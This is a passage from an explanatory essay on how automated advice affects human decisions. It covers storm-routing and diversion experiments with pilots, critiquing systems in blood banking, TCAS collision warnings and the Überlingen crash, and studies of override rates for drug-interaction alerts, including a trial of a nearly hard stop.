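However, the sketchers did worse in the second case, a flight from Oakland to Joliet. Pilots could pass a line of storms to the north or the south. The southern storm looked smaller, but the southern route had headwinds and the northern route had tailwinds. Four of the ten sketchers went south, which took about 8 minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Nine of the pilots with the constraints tool and all ten with the automatic tool went north.

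Eight of the ten sketchers had explored both directions, more than in either of the other groups, but this did not lead them to the better one. Three of them never opened the wind display and did not realise they would be flying into a headwind. The computer always included the winds in its calculations.

Case 3 was difficult for the sketchers too. Two of them made six attempts each before settling on a route. Another planned a route east around the entire storm system, which used 24% more fuel than the western route. He is one of the nine sketchers counted as avoiding the computer's bad route, so that count overstates how well the group planned.

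The tenth sketcher chose the bad route without any help. At each navigation point, he chose which one to fly to next. At Pueblo he picked the leg towards Amarillo because it was farther from a storm. His next choice took him farther east, towards the gap between the two severe cells. Layton and colleagues identify this as elimination by aspects, a strategy described by the psychologist Amos Tversky, in which people discard options that fail on one attribute and never compare the remaining ones as wholes. He had also judged the first part of the flight by the forecast map, which showed storms south of Pueblo that were not there yet. In the debriefing he said the western route was clearly preferable.

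His error closely resembles the error in the automatic group, including the change of mind afterwards. People use such shortcuts with or without a computer. When a computer suggests a plan, the shortcut can lead people to accept it by default. If the suggestion is good, as in the second case, the habit does little harm. Layton and colleagues therefore reject the rule that designers should keep people involved by automating less. Pilots who had to draw their own routes were thoroughly involved, but their plans still wasted fuel, and one was dangerous.

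The suggestion had no clear effect in the fourth case. A single storm near Dallas lay between Albuquerque and New Orleans. The northern route was slightly shorter, but the storm was drifting toward it. The southern route took 3 minutes longer and used about 2% more fuel. Seven pilots in the automatic group followed the suggestion to go north, compared with five in each of the other groups, a difference too small to mean much. There were so few sensible routes that pilots could find and compare them all without help. They also had good reasons to disagree, since some cared more about saving fuel and others about staying farther from the storm, and even a perfect calculation of time and fuel would not have settled which of them was right.

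### Dispatchers, and a later test with diversions

The researchers repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights and follow them from the ground. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes this second experiment, which used the same software. Smith (1997) draws on both groups in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*. A brittle system works well in the situations its designers foresaw and fails badly in others. The usual safeguard is to leave the final decision to a person. Smith concludes that an early recommendation weakens this safeguard, because it influences how people assess the situation as well as how they evaluate the alternatives. A poor recommendation can strongly influence them to decide badly.

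The dispatchers showed the effect too, so it is less likely to be specific to pilots. But they used the same tools in an identical experiment, so their results do not make it more likely that the effect is common across situations.

In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) asked 32 professional pilots to choose an airport after something had gone wrong on a simulated flight. The pilots were split into four groups of eight. The first group had a system that recommended up to three airports. The second had one that made no recommendations but marked possible problems in yellow and red, both before and during the emergency. The third had the coloured marks before the emergency and recommendations during it. The fourth was a comparison group with no AI, which had a plain table of the same information.

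In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The system recommended Hanover, the usual alternative. But other flights bound for Hamburg would divert there too, and the system had no data on traffic. The experimenters had told the pilots that the system used only the information shown in the table. Any pilot who asked about traffic learned that Hanover was running out of room, so the pilots who chose Hanover were the ones who had not thought to ask.

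Six of the eight pilots with recommendations chose Hanover, compared with one of the eight with the plain table. Four chose it with the coloured marks alone and three with both kinds of support. Only the difference between the first two groups was statistically significant, on a test only for an increase. The sixfold ratio is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.92 to 39. The groups are as small as in the storm experiment, but chance is a less likely explanation for both results because they were similar despite different pilots, tasks and flaws in the advice.

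As in Case 3, the pilots who chose badly had usually thought of other options. All eight in the recommendation group came up with airports of their own. Five also considered the recommended ones, and all five chose Hanover. Of the three who ignored the recommendations, two thought of the traffic. Ignoring the advice was their own choice, so these three may simply have been more careful pilots. The scenario involved no time pressure, so haste cannot explain the result.

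Zhang and colleagues describe the difference as backward versus forward reasoning. A pilot who reasons backward starts from the proposed answer and looks for something wrong with it, while one who reasons forward starts from the situation and works towards an answer. Backward reasoning can catch a flaw that the display shows, such as too little fuel, but it is poorly suited to noticing missing information, because nothing about the recommended airport looks wrong.

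Coloured marks can push people away from an option even when the system recommends no action. Berlin's runways were slightly wet, which the system marked in red. Pilots with the plain table dismissed the wet runways in a few words or did not mention them. Many of those who saw the red mark also judged the runways safe, but found the colour hard to ignore. One explained why he had looked at Hanover: "To me, red is always intuitively, it doesn't look so good."

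In another scenario, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and the system recommended diverting to Casablanca. The experimenters expected resistance, because four pilots they had consulted beforehand preferred Faro or a return to Tenerife. But 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight without AI, because it was about ten minutes closer. If all the pilots had received the recommendation, their agreement would have looked like strong evidence that it had influenced them.

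In the same emergency, pilots who received a recommendation decided 82 seconds faster on average if they had also used the coloured marks during normal flight. The evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.07), but the pilots' comments suggest a reason. Many in the faster group had already picked Casablanca in case something urgent happened, so the recommendation confirmed their plan, while the others first had to check the recommendation. In a thesis on AI decision support, Zhang concludes that recommendations can be useful but should come towards the end of the decision process.

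### Critiquing: advice after the person has proposed an answer

Layton and colleagues suggested several remedies for the failure in Case 3. The computer could show the best route in each direction, so that the pilot has to look at the weather to choose between them. It could also warn when a route passes too close to a developing storm, or withhold that route. They added that people might fixate on whatever routes the computer offered and miss a better one, which is the problem with level 3 of the automation scale.

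Smith and other colleagues, led by Stephanie Guerlain, tested critiquing, a more thorough change to the order of work in which the system comments only after the operator has proposed at least part of a decision. A critiquing system needs the person's answer as input, so it cannot supply the first option. AI Consult, which reviews clinicians' decisions in Kenyan clinics, is a current example. Critiquing partly resembles cognitive forcing, in which an interface makes people think before they accept advice, but in critiquing their thinking also determines what the advice is about.

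The test took place in blood banking. Before some transfusions, a medical technologist has to identify the antibodies in a patient's blood, because donor blood with a matching antigen can cause a dangerous reaction. The technologist mixes the patient's serum with several samples of red cells whose antigens are known, sees which samples react, and rules out antibodies that don't fit the pattern. The patient may have more than one antibody, and one can mask another. As in planning a route around storms, the technologist reaches the answer through a series of smaller decisions, and a mistake in one can lead to mistakes in the rest.

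*The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) compared technologists who used a critiquing system with others who had no decision support. Across four cases, the group with the system misdiagnosed significantly less often. The probability of a difference this large arising by chance was below 5 in a million, which is far stronger evidence than anything in the flight-planning counts. But in the case where the computer was not fully competent, the technologists showed only a trend towards improvement, which could have been due to chance.

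That last result is the most relevant to Case 3 because it concerns people working with a system that has reached the limits of its knowledge. In that situation, the technologists at least did not do noticeably worse than those without help. Guerlain and colleagues say critiquing is valuable partly because it lets people judge the computer's reasoning. People who have already worked through a case can weigh an objection against their own reasons, which they may not have if they begin with a finished answer.

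The experiment showed that critiquing was better than no help. It could not measure how much better critiquing would be than an early recommendation from the same system, because no group received the computer's answer at the start.

In the storm cases, critiquing could in principle combine the strengths of the different tools. A pilot would draw the route leg by leg, and so look closely at the gap between the storms. The computer could then flag the headwind in the second case or the 24% extra fuel in the third. But it would still treat the forecast as certain. It might flag turbulence on a western route, but it would flag nothing on the route through the gap. A pilot who found that route unaided would get no warning and could easily take that as approval.

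## Collision warnings that pilots must obey

Critiquing works only if the operator has time to propose an answer first. The pilots of two airliners on a collision course may have half a minute, and neither crew knows what the other has decided. Aviation uses almost the reverse of critiquing here. A computer gives the crew a manoeuvre, and the rules require them to fly it.

### Opposite commands for two aircraft

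The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, works independently of air traffic control. Once a second it queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, the radio units that report altitude, and estimates whether any of those aircraft will come dangerously close. Its first alert is a traffic advisory. A voice calls "traffic, traffic", and the other aircraft turns amber on a small map. The crew should look for the other aircraft and prepare, but not manoeuvre on this alert alone.

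If the danger persists, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, which names a vertical manoeuvre such as "climb, climb" or "descend, descend". On many displays, a red arc marks the vertical speeds to avoid and a green arc marks the speed to fly. *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017), a study by Europe's air traffic organisation, EUROCONTROL, says pilots must respond within five seconds, or within 2.5 seconds if the advisory changes. A resolution advisory is a level 4 suggestion on the ten-level scale of automation, but the rules leave pilots little freedom to decline it.

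When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew receives a command to climb and the other a command to descend.

separation if they move in opposite directions = a + b

separation if they move in the same direction = |a − b|

When two aircraft at the same height each climb or descend 300 feet, they end up either 600 feet apart or still at the same height. A crew can therefore follow its own advisory exactly and gain no vertical separation if the other crew moves in the same direction.

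Law (2002), who managed EUROCONTROL's collision-avoidance programme, described several such incidents. In one, a Boeing 747 obeyed a command to descend and moved 1,200 feet from its path. The pilot of a smaller BAe 146 could see the 747 but not that it was descending, because its nose still pointed upwards. The controller had also misinformed him about its height. The BAe 146 pilot ignored his command to climb and descended too, and the aircraft passed 100 feet apart vertically and half a nautical mile apart horizontally.

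In two other incidents, TCAS commanded a climb when a Boeing 737 was already at its maximum certified altitude. One pilot descended instead, which looked reasonable but increased the danger because the other aircraft was correctly descending. The other pilot managed to climb only about 100 feet, but this added to the separation that the other crew achieved by descending.

### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

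On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 with 69 people aboard was flying from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on courses that crossed near Überlingen. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both while his colleague rested.

The controller was also handling a delayed Airbus from another workstation. According to *T154 / B752, en-route, Uberlingen Germany, 2002*, an account by the aviation-safety library SKYbrary, the radar's visual conflict alert was unavailable because of maintenance, and the controller did not remember this. That alert would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. An audible alert sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the control room heard it.

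The timings in the table come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's accident investigation agency. On the Tu-154, an instructor was in command, a captain under supervision was flying, and a copilot with no official role sat behind them.

| Seconds before collision | Tu-154 | Boeing 757 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS issues a traffic advisory | TCAS issues a traffic advisory; the copilot is away from his seat |
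| 43 | The controller begins an order to descend quickly to 35,000 feet; the instructor tells the captain to descend | |
| 36 | TCAS commands a climb as the captain pushes the nose down | TCAS commands a descent; the pilot begins one about two seconds later |
| 33 | The copilot points out the command to climb; the instructor answers, "He is guiding us down" | |
| 30 | The captain pulls back, and the descent stops steepening | |
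| 29 | The controller repeats the order; the instructor acknowledges it | |
| 27 | The captain pushes the nose down again | |
| 22 | | TCAS commands a faster descent; the copilot is back |
| 13 | | The crew report a "TCAS descent", but the controller does not hear them |
| 8 | TCAS commands a faster climb; the copilot again points out the command | |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

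All 71 people died. Each aircraft had descended about 1,100 feet, but because they descended together, the vertical distance between them had hardly changed.

The Tu-154 crew had noticed the danger. They had been discussing the other aircraft for more than a minute and a half, and their display showed it at their own altitude. They also heard the command to climb. They did not know that the Boeing's crew had received the opposite command, although this was likely because TCAS coordinates the commands it gives to two aircraft. The controller did not know about either command.

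The controller's next message made a climb look more dangerous. He told the Tu-154 crew that there was traffic to their right at 36,000 feet, when it was to their left and beginning to descend. The crew were now below 36,000 feet, so a climb seemed to lead back towards the traffic. Russia made this point in a dissenting statement, which the BFU printed with its appendices, *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*. In a statement in the same appendices, Switzerland said that the first two advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately.

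The crew had also received the controller's order seven seconds before the advisory. By the time TCAS commanded a climb, the instructor had already chosen to descend. The copilot correctly objected, but the instructor overruled him by citing the controller's authority. The captain's brief pull on the controls suggests that he hesitated, but the repeated order seems to have ended that.

### What the manuals said about priority

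Pilots elsewhere might have done the same. Soon after the collision, Learmount, a journalist at Flight International, spoke to individual pilots from British, Danish and Russian operators and from two European pilots' unions. They said they would probably have followed the controller's two urgent orders, even though they knew their procedures gave TCAS priority. Russian pilots told him that controllers' orders came first.

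The Tu-154 operator's manual was contradictory. It banned manoeuvres against a resolution advisory, but called air traffic control the "main and major condition of collision avoidance" and TCAS an "additional instrument". Neither of the Tu-154's two pilots had ever responded to a real resolution advisory, and they had not practised doing so in a simulator because theirs had no TCAS.

The Boeing operator's manual was clearer, requiring an immediate response to an advisory and banning any manoeuvre in the opposite direction. A crew could disregard an advisory only after positively identifying the other aircraft and establishing that they did not need to change path. International guidance quoted by the BFU already stated that pilots should follow TCAS if it conflicted with a controller's instructions. But the investigators found the rules as a whole incomplete, inconsistent between countries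 and partly contradictory, and listed this among the causes.

Two Japan Airlines jets had narrowly escaped a similar collision on 31 January 2001. Law's bulletin describes an incident that matches this near miss, though it gives no date or airline. A controller had mistakenly cleared a Boeing 747 and a DC-10 to the same altitude. He then tried to tell the DC-10 to descend but garbled its call sign, and the 747's pilot thought the order was for him. TCAS commanded the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's pilot could see the DC-10 and kept descending. His airline's procedures allowed this because they ranked avoidance by sight above TCAS.

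At the last moment the DC-10's pilot saw the 747 at his own height and stopped descending. The 747's pilot made a violent manoeuvre that injured passengers and flight attendants, and his aircraft passed a reported 10 metres below the DC-10. In both cases, a crew had begun to follow a controller's order before TCAS contradicted it. In Japan, the pilots' eyesight probably helped to save them in the final seconds, but the 747's pilot had also rejected the advisory because he trusted his eyesight.

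### The rule and the reasons for it

Three months after Überlingen, the BFU recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization require pilots to obey resolution advisories whatever a controller told them before, during or after the advisory. The international rule, as EUROCONTROL set it out in 2017, requires pilots to respond immediately unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or the ground take priority over the advisory. Seeing the other aircraft does not exempt pilots from responding, and they must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. Once a crew reports that it is following an advisory, the controller must stop trying to change the aircraft's path.

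One reason pilots must obey TCAS is that it has better data at close range. Law notes that TCAS updates every second and can receive altitudes in steps of 25 feet, while controllers' radar updated every 4 to 10 seconds in steps of 100 feet. When an aircraft was climbing or descending, the altitude on a controller's screen could lag by up to 500 feet. Pilots looking out of the window can misjudge another aircraft's height or watch the wrong aircraft.

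The pilots who received the false engine-fire warning could have found that it was false by checking their other instruments. But when a crew receives a resolution advisory, the obvious checks are less reliable than the warning system itself, and every second spent on them leaves less time to climb or descend.

The other reason pilots must obey is that when both aircraft receive a resolution advisory, the commands are opposite, and a pilot who disobeys can defeat the other's. This applies to fewer encounters than Überlingen might suggest. In a year of European radar data, both aircraft received an advisory in only 172 of 1,084 encounters, about one in six. But a pilot cannot tell from the cockpit whether the other aircraft has also received one, so a rule that applied only to coordinated advisories would be unusable.

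### How often pilots comply

Estimates of compliance depend heavily on how researchers measure it. In earlier figures collected by EUROCONTROL, the share of advisories not followed ranged from 1% to 35%. The low figure came from a keyword search of databases. The high figure, from 2011, included 21% of advisories in which pilots flew the wrong vertical speed, 11% in which they did not react and 3% in which they went the wrong way. EUROCONTROL then surveyed pilots, received 3,800 responses from 90 countries, and estimated that pilots do not follow about 11% of advisories.

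In coordinated encounters, both crews have to comply. If each crew independently followed 89% of its advisories, both would do so in only about 79% of these encounters.

The radar data come from Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*. They examined 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, and judged most of them by two methods. In the first, they counted an advisory as followed if the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed. By this measure, pilots had followed 38% of advisories after 8 seconds and 55% after 12.

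The first method can be unfair to pilots who respond normally. A pilot in level flight who takes the permitted five seconds to react needs another 3.1 seconds to reach a descent of 1,500 feet per minute, and a pilot who was climbing needs longer. The second method therefore allowed for reaction time and normal acceleration. By this method, 55% of pilots were complying after 8 seconds and 54% after 12. Another 31% and 28%, respectively, were moving in the right direction but too weakly.

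The two methods differ most on the most dangerous error, which is doing the opposite of the command. After eight seconds, the first method classed 34% of responses as opposite, compared with 1% by the second. Many of the pilots in the first group had been told to level off and had not done so yet, which makes the 34% figure poor evidence that a third of pilots defy TCAS. By both methods, however, pilots correctly followed at most about a third of commands to climb or descend.

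In close encounters, separations were smaller when pilots complied less fully with commands. After commands to descend, the average vertical distance was 407 feet when pilots followed the command (4 cases), 295 feet when they responded too weakly (12 cases) and 60 feet when they went the wrong way (2 cases). Michalski and Drozdowski caution that such small numbers may not be representative.

A strict definition can make good compliance look mediocre. In a laboratory study, *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) found that pilots complied for 96.6% of an advisory's duration on average, but complied fully in only 68% of runs.

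### Why pilots disagree with the system

In EUROCONTROL's survey, pilots who rejected an advisory without a valid reason did so in more than 70% of cases because they thought they could see the other aircraft. But such sightings cannot be the whole explanation, since Michalski and Drozdowski also found poor compliance at high altitudes, where pilots are less likely to see other traffic.

Many advisories may also seem unnecessary to pilots. About 65% of those in the radar study were commands to level off, which TCAS typically issues when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast towards its assigned altitude and another aircraft is at the next one. The crew already intends to level off 1,000 feet away, but TCAS calculates the risk from how fast the aircraft are closing.

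Amy Pritchett and John Hansman studied this kind of disagreement on closely spaced parallel approaches, where two aircraft fly side by side towards neighbouring runways. *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands* (1997) describes an earlier simulator experiment in which pilots did not follow commands from a modified version of TCAS in 40% of approaches, and lost safe separation more often when they didn't. They appeared to judge danger by whether the other aircraft had entered a zone between the two approach paths, an intuitive test that performs worse than the criteria designed for alerting systems.

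In a follow-up, Pritchett and Hansman displayed either this intuitive zone or the boundary used by a better alerting system. Twelve people flew 36 runs each, and the instructions allowed them to disregard the alerts. Without automatic alerts, they tended to react according to whichever boundary was displayed. When the alerts used the better boundary, people reacted closest to the alert if the display showed that boundary and furthest from it if the display showed the intuitive zone. This last pattern was not statistically significant, and none of the participants was an airline pilot.

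The results suggest that pilots sometimes disobey because they have made a reasonable judgement using different criteria from the system's. Showing pilots the system's criteria might bring the two into closer agreement, but it can't be relied on to improve compliance. In Pritchett and Fleming's later study, changes to the traffic display had no significant effect, while a training programme improved compliance.

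Clearer commands can help too. An older version of TCAS used the advisory "adjust vertical speed, adjust" to tell pilots to climb or descend more slowly. EUROCONTROL found many cases in which pilots climbed or descended faster instead. They had misunderstood the advisory rather than rejected it, so version 7.1 replaced it with "level off, level off".

### When a command is worse than a description

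An experiment on aircraft icing provides evidence against commands. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) divided 27 pilots into three groups of nine. One group had a status display, which showed the icing condition, another had a command display, which told them what to do, and the third had no aid. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches.

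Pilots with either display performed better than pilots with no aid when the display's information was right, and worse when it was wrong. The drop in performance was particularly large with command displays and with unfamiliar kinds of icing. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless designers can guarantee that the aid is perfectly reliable.

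TCAS is not perfectly reliable, but avoiding a collision differs from dealing with icing because two crews must choose different actions. A status display can show both crews the same danger, but it doesn't assign one to climb and the other to descend, so two sensible crews with perfect information about the present could still both decide to descend. The Tu-154 crew had such a display and used it for more than a minute and a half, but it could not show them what the Boeing's crew would do.

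The Boeing's crew are the hardest case for the rule that pilots must obey TCAS, because they obeyed it and died. Both aircraft carried version 7.0, which, according to EUROCONTROL, failed to reverse an advisory when two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other's altitude. The aircraft at Überlingen were that close as they descended together, and TCAS kept commanding the Boeing to descend, although that command was right only if the other crew complied with theirs.

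Version 7.1 can detect that one aircraft is not following its advisory and reverse the other aircraft's advisory. It does so only when at least 10 seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least 4 seconds remain before the closest approach. At Überlingen, those limits would have left 22 seconds for a reversal.

Russia argued that the Boeing's crew could have avoided the collision, since they were on the same radio frequency and could hear the controller ordering the Tu-154 to descend. But if they had broken the rule and climbed, they would have been gambling that the Tu-154 would keep descending. Its captain had briefly pulled back on the controls six seconds after the command to climb. If he had gone on to obey that command, the two aircraft could have collided while climbing.

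For these reasons the rule is probably better than leaving each crew to decide, but it makes pilots depend on choices that others made long before the flight. Designers decide how close is too close and when TCAS may reverse a command, and regulators decide that pilots must obey even when they can see the other aircraft. When the designers overlook a situation, as they did in version 7.0, a crew that obeys has little protection.

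At the time of the collision, German regulations kept pilots legally responsible for avoiding collisions even when they were following advice from onboard equipment. Under American guidance, a crew that did not respond to an advisory effectively took responsibility for the safety of the flight.

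## Drug-interaction alerts: warnings ignored and warnings that block

Doctors can dismiss almost any warning about the drugs they prescribe, and usually do, whereas pilots must obey a collision warning. When a clinician enters a prescription in a hospital's electronic ordering system, the software compares the new drug with the patient's other drugs and displays an alert if its database lists an interaction between them. These checks are simple to install because ready-made databases sort the interactions by severity, according to *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019). A US government incentive programme required the checks in electronic health records, although the evidence for them was weaker than for some others, such as warnings to adjust a dose for patients with poor kidney function.

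Warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, shows why the right response to an alert is often unclear. The antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole strengthens warfarin's effect, so a patient who takes both is more likely to bleed. A doctor who sees the alert can choose another antibiotic, or prescribe both drugs but lower the warfarin dose and test the patient's blood more often. An alert that only names the two drugs doesn't help the doctor choose between these options.

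*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) calls an alert passive if it appears on the screen without requiring a response, and interruptive if the clinician has to respond before continuing. An interruptive alert is typically a pop-up window with buttons to accept or override the warning, and it may ask for a reason from a list. A hard stop blocks the order, but Wright and colleagues say hospitals rarely use one, even for severe interactions.

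### What an override rate can and cannot show

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviews 44 studies of interaction alerts and estimates that clinicians override 79.8% of them (95% CI: 73.0% to 86.7%). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. Wright and colleagues collected a year of data from ten American healthcare organisations, where clinicians overrode 91% of 3.1 million interaction alerts. The rate was below 79% at only one of the ten.

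Very different behaviour can produce the same override rate, so a high rate is not enough to establish that the alerts are useless or that the clinicians are careless. Suppose that 20 of every 100 alerts concern a real danger. A clinician who heeds exactly those 20 overrides 80% of alerts and makes no mistakes. Another who dismisses 80% of alerts at random misses, on average, 16 of the 20 dangers.

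To tell these clinicians apart, researchers have to examine individual cases, usually by having pharmacists or physicians read the patient's chart and judge whether the override was appropriate. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) did this in primary care, where clinicians had accepted 40% of 24,849 interaction alerts. The researchers sampled 496 overrides and judged 68.2% of them appropriate.

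In other studies, the share of alerts inappropriately overridden ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, according to O'Sullivan and colleagues. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, list two studies that both covered 2009 to 2011 and found almost the same override rate for interaction alerts, about 60%. Reviewers judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate in the study by Slight and colleagues, but only 12% in the other. Some of that gap may be due to each team writing its own criteria.

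Five of the 23 studies in Poly and colleagues' review counted injuries, which is a firmer test, and all five found more adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides. For interaction alerts, there were 11.4 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.0 per 100 appropriate ones. The reviewers' judgements therefore reflected a real difference in risk, although patients whose doctors overrode an alert inappropriately may also have been sicker to begin with. Most inappropriate overrides did no detectable harm. If four-fifths of overrides were appropriate, 100 overrides would lead to about 2.3 events after inappropriate ones and 1.6 after appropriate ones, so many of the injuries would still occur even if doctors judged perfectly which alerts to override.

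Clinicians may also act on an alert after overriding it, for example by finishing the order and reducing the dose later. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, found three studies that measured acceptance both by counting clicks and by searching patients' charts for changes. Acceptance rates were about twice as high on average when measured from charts, and in one study the rate was 18% by clicks and 47% by charts. For some of the overrides that Wright and colleagues collected, clinicians gave reasons that showed they agreed with the alert, such as "Order this agent, will stop other drug".

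Stated reasons can also mislead in the other direction. At the ten organisations, about 40% of the overrides with a recorded reason fell into the category "will monitor or take precautions". But Hussain and colleagues cite a finding by Slight's group that charts showed evidence of monitoring for only 36% of clinicians' promises to monitor. The alert's design may partly explain this. At all but one of the organisations, clinicians could not order the blood test or heart tracing from the alert window and had to remember to order it separately.

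Alerts can also improve prescribing even when clinicians override most of them, because an alert that changes one order in five still changes many orders. In the review by Bell and colleagues, 58 of 69 studies of prescribing alerts of all kinds reported a benefit. Randomised trials, which were the better-designed studies, reported a benefit less often (8 of 13) than studies that measured prescribing before and after a change (50 of 56). Only 11 of the 69 studies examined patient outcomes, as did just five of the 44 studies covered by O'Sullivan and colleagues.

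### The trial of a nearly hard stop

If clinicians ignore warnings, a hospital can make the warnings harder to ignore. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested this at two Philadelphia hospitals in a randomised trial published in 2010. They chose the interaction between warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole because, Strom told Penn Medicine, it was "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter."

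The trial included 1,981 clinicians, nearly all resident physicians and the rest nurse practitioners. Half were assigned to receive the new alert. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the alert appeared whenever one of these clinicians ordered both drugs at once, or ordered one for a patient already taking the other. A pop-up window displayed a message that the computer could not process the order because of a significant potential interaction. For the control group, the hospitals kept their existing practice, in which a pharmacist telephoned clinicians to warn them about the combination.

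The researchers called their alert "nearly" hard because clinicians could get past it in two ways. They could state in the order that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that threatens people with weak immune systems. For any other purpose, they had to phone the pharmacist, who could enter the order for them. Penn Medicine describes the method as deliberately inconvenient.

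The university's ethics board had at first objected to the trial because it thought the block so obviously beneficial that withholding it from the control group might be unethical. It let the trial go ahead on condition that the researchers monitored it for harm to patients.

The alert strongly affected prescribing. The researchers defined the desired response as not re-entering the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded this way to 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the group with the block and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group. After adjustment, the odds of re-entering the drug were about one-eighth as high with the block (95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 0.045 to 0.33).

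However, the monitoring found four patients whose treatment the block had delayed or prevented, and the trial ended about a month early. *The CPOE patient safety dogma is gradually coming apart at the seams* (doctorrw, 2010), a physician's blog post, gives the details from the published paper. Of the two patients who needed the antibiotic, one received it three days late, although the hospital's infectious-disease specialists had recommended it, and the other never received it. Of the two who needed warfarin, one received it a day late and the other three days late.

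The designers had foreseen that some patients would need both drugs, but they had built only one such case into the software. For every other justified order, the clinician had to make a telephone call. Strom thought clinicians had probably been distracted partway through and never made the call, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Unlike clicking "override", telephoning a colleague is a separate task that the clinician has to remember. If the clinician forgets, the patient goes without the drug, and the screen may not show that anyone still intends to give it.

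The trial's main measure could not reveal this problem, because it counted both a clinician who gave up a dangerous order and one who forgot a necessary order as giving the desired response. The measure may also have been unfair to the pharmacists, since it would not have counted a change that followed a telephone call more than ten minutes later.

The trial did not measure bleeding, so it is unclear whether the block did more harm than good. If clinicians with the block had re-entered orders as often as the control group, about 26 of their 194 orders would have stayed cancelled instead of 111. The block therefore stopped about 85 additional orders, at least for ten minutes, and the researchers found four delays, or one for every 21 orders stopped. If a delay were as bad as a serious bleed, the block would have been worthwhile only if more than 1 in 21 of the stopped orders would have caused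 such a bleed. This ratio is also very uncertain because it is based on only four delays.

The antibiotic is the best single drug for some serious infections, and David Bates, a patient-safety researcher who wrote an editorial on the trial, judged that for patients who needed it, going without it was riskier than the interaction. Penn Medicine says the delays harmed none of the four patients, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the block "actually hurt people". The two accounts may differ on whether a delay in necessary treatment is itself a harm.

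There was also less reason to force compliance here than in the cockpit, because a hospital doctor can give both drugs and use frequent blood tests to watch for signs of danger. Penn Medicine notes that about 300 patients a year received both drugs at its hospitals, sometimes for good reason. The hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call.

Strom told Reuters Health that hard stops still suit situations with no alternative, such as an order for isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects, for a pregnant woman. Such an order is almost never justified, so a block would rarely delay one that is. TechTarget reports that a separate review of hard stops cites a study in which clinicians accepted them well, probably because they rarely encountered them.

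### A softer alert from the same group

During the same period, the researchers tested a milder way of making clinicians stop and think. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) examined orders for warfarin together with non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs, a group of common painkillers that includes ibuprofen. The trial randomised 1,963 clinicians, half to a standard passive alert and half to a customised alert that they had to answer. The customised alert asked for a "reason for override", according to the trial's registry entry, reproduced by Syfrah (2009). The table compares the two trials.

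| | Nearly hard stop | Alert requiring a response |
|---|---|---|
| Drug ordered with warfarin | Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole | An anti-inflammatory drug |
| Control group | Call from a pharmacist | Passive alert |
| Desired response with the new alert | 111 of 194 (57.2%) | 114 of 464 (25%) |
| Desired response in the control group | 20 of 148 (13.5%) | 154 of 560 (28%) |
| Adjusted odds ratio for the undesired response (95% confidence interval) | 0.12 (0.045 to 0.33) | 1.22 (0.69 to 2.16) |

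Requiring a response had no detectable benefit, and the result was slightly worse than with the passive alert. The confidence interval allows for a moderate improvement, but not one close to the effect of the block. The difference between the two trials' results can't be attributed entirely to asking versus blocking, because the trials also differed in the second drug and in what the control groups received. The second trial had no group without alerts, so it could not test whether passive alerts help.

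Still, requiring a reason seems to be a weak obstacle. Hussain and colleagues compared alert designs across 39 articles and found no sign that asking for a reason made prescribers accept more alerts. Wright and colleagues note that when software requires a typed explanation, clinicians often enter a space or random characters. About 4% of the reasons that clinicians at the ten organisations chose from lists were unrelated to drug interactions (for example, "Patient is NOT pregnant").

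### Alert fatigue

Answers like these suggest that some clinicians no longer read the warning. Hussain and colleagues define alert fatigue as the habit of overriding alerts that develops when too many are irrelevant. The term comes from research on alarms in aviation and nuclear power, and the habit is a form of the cry-wolf effect. They describe an extreme case, a 1997 crash that investigators attributed to alarm fatigue. Air traffic controllers had disabled an alarm for aircraft flying too low because it gave so many false warnings.

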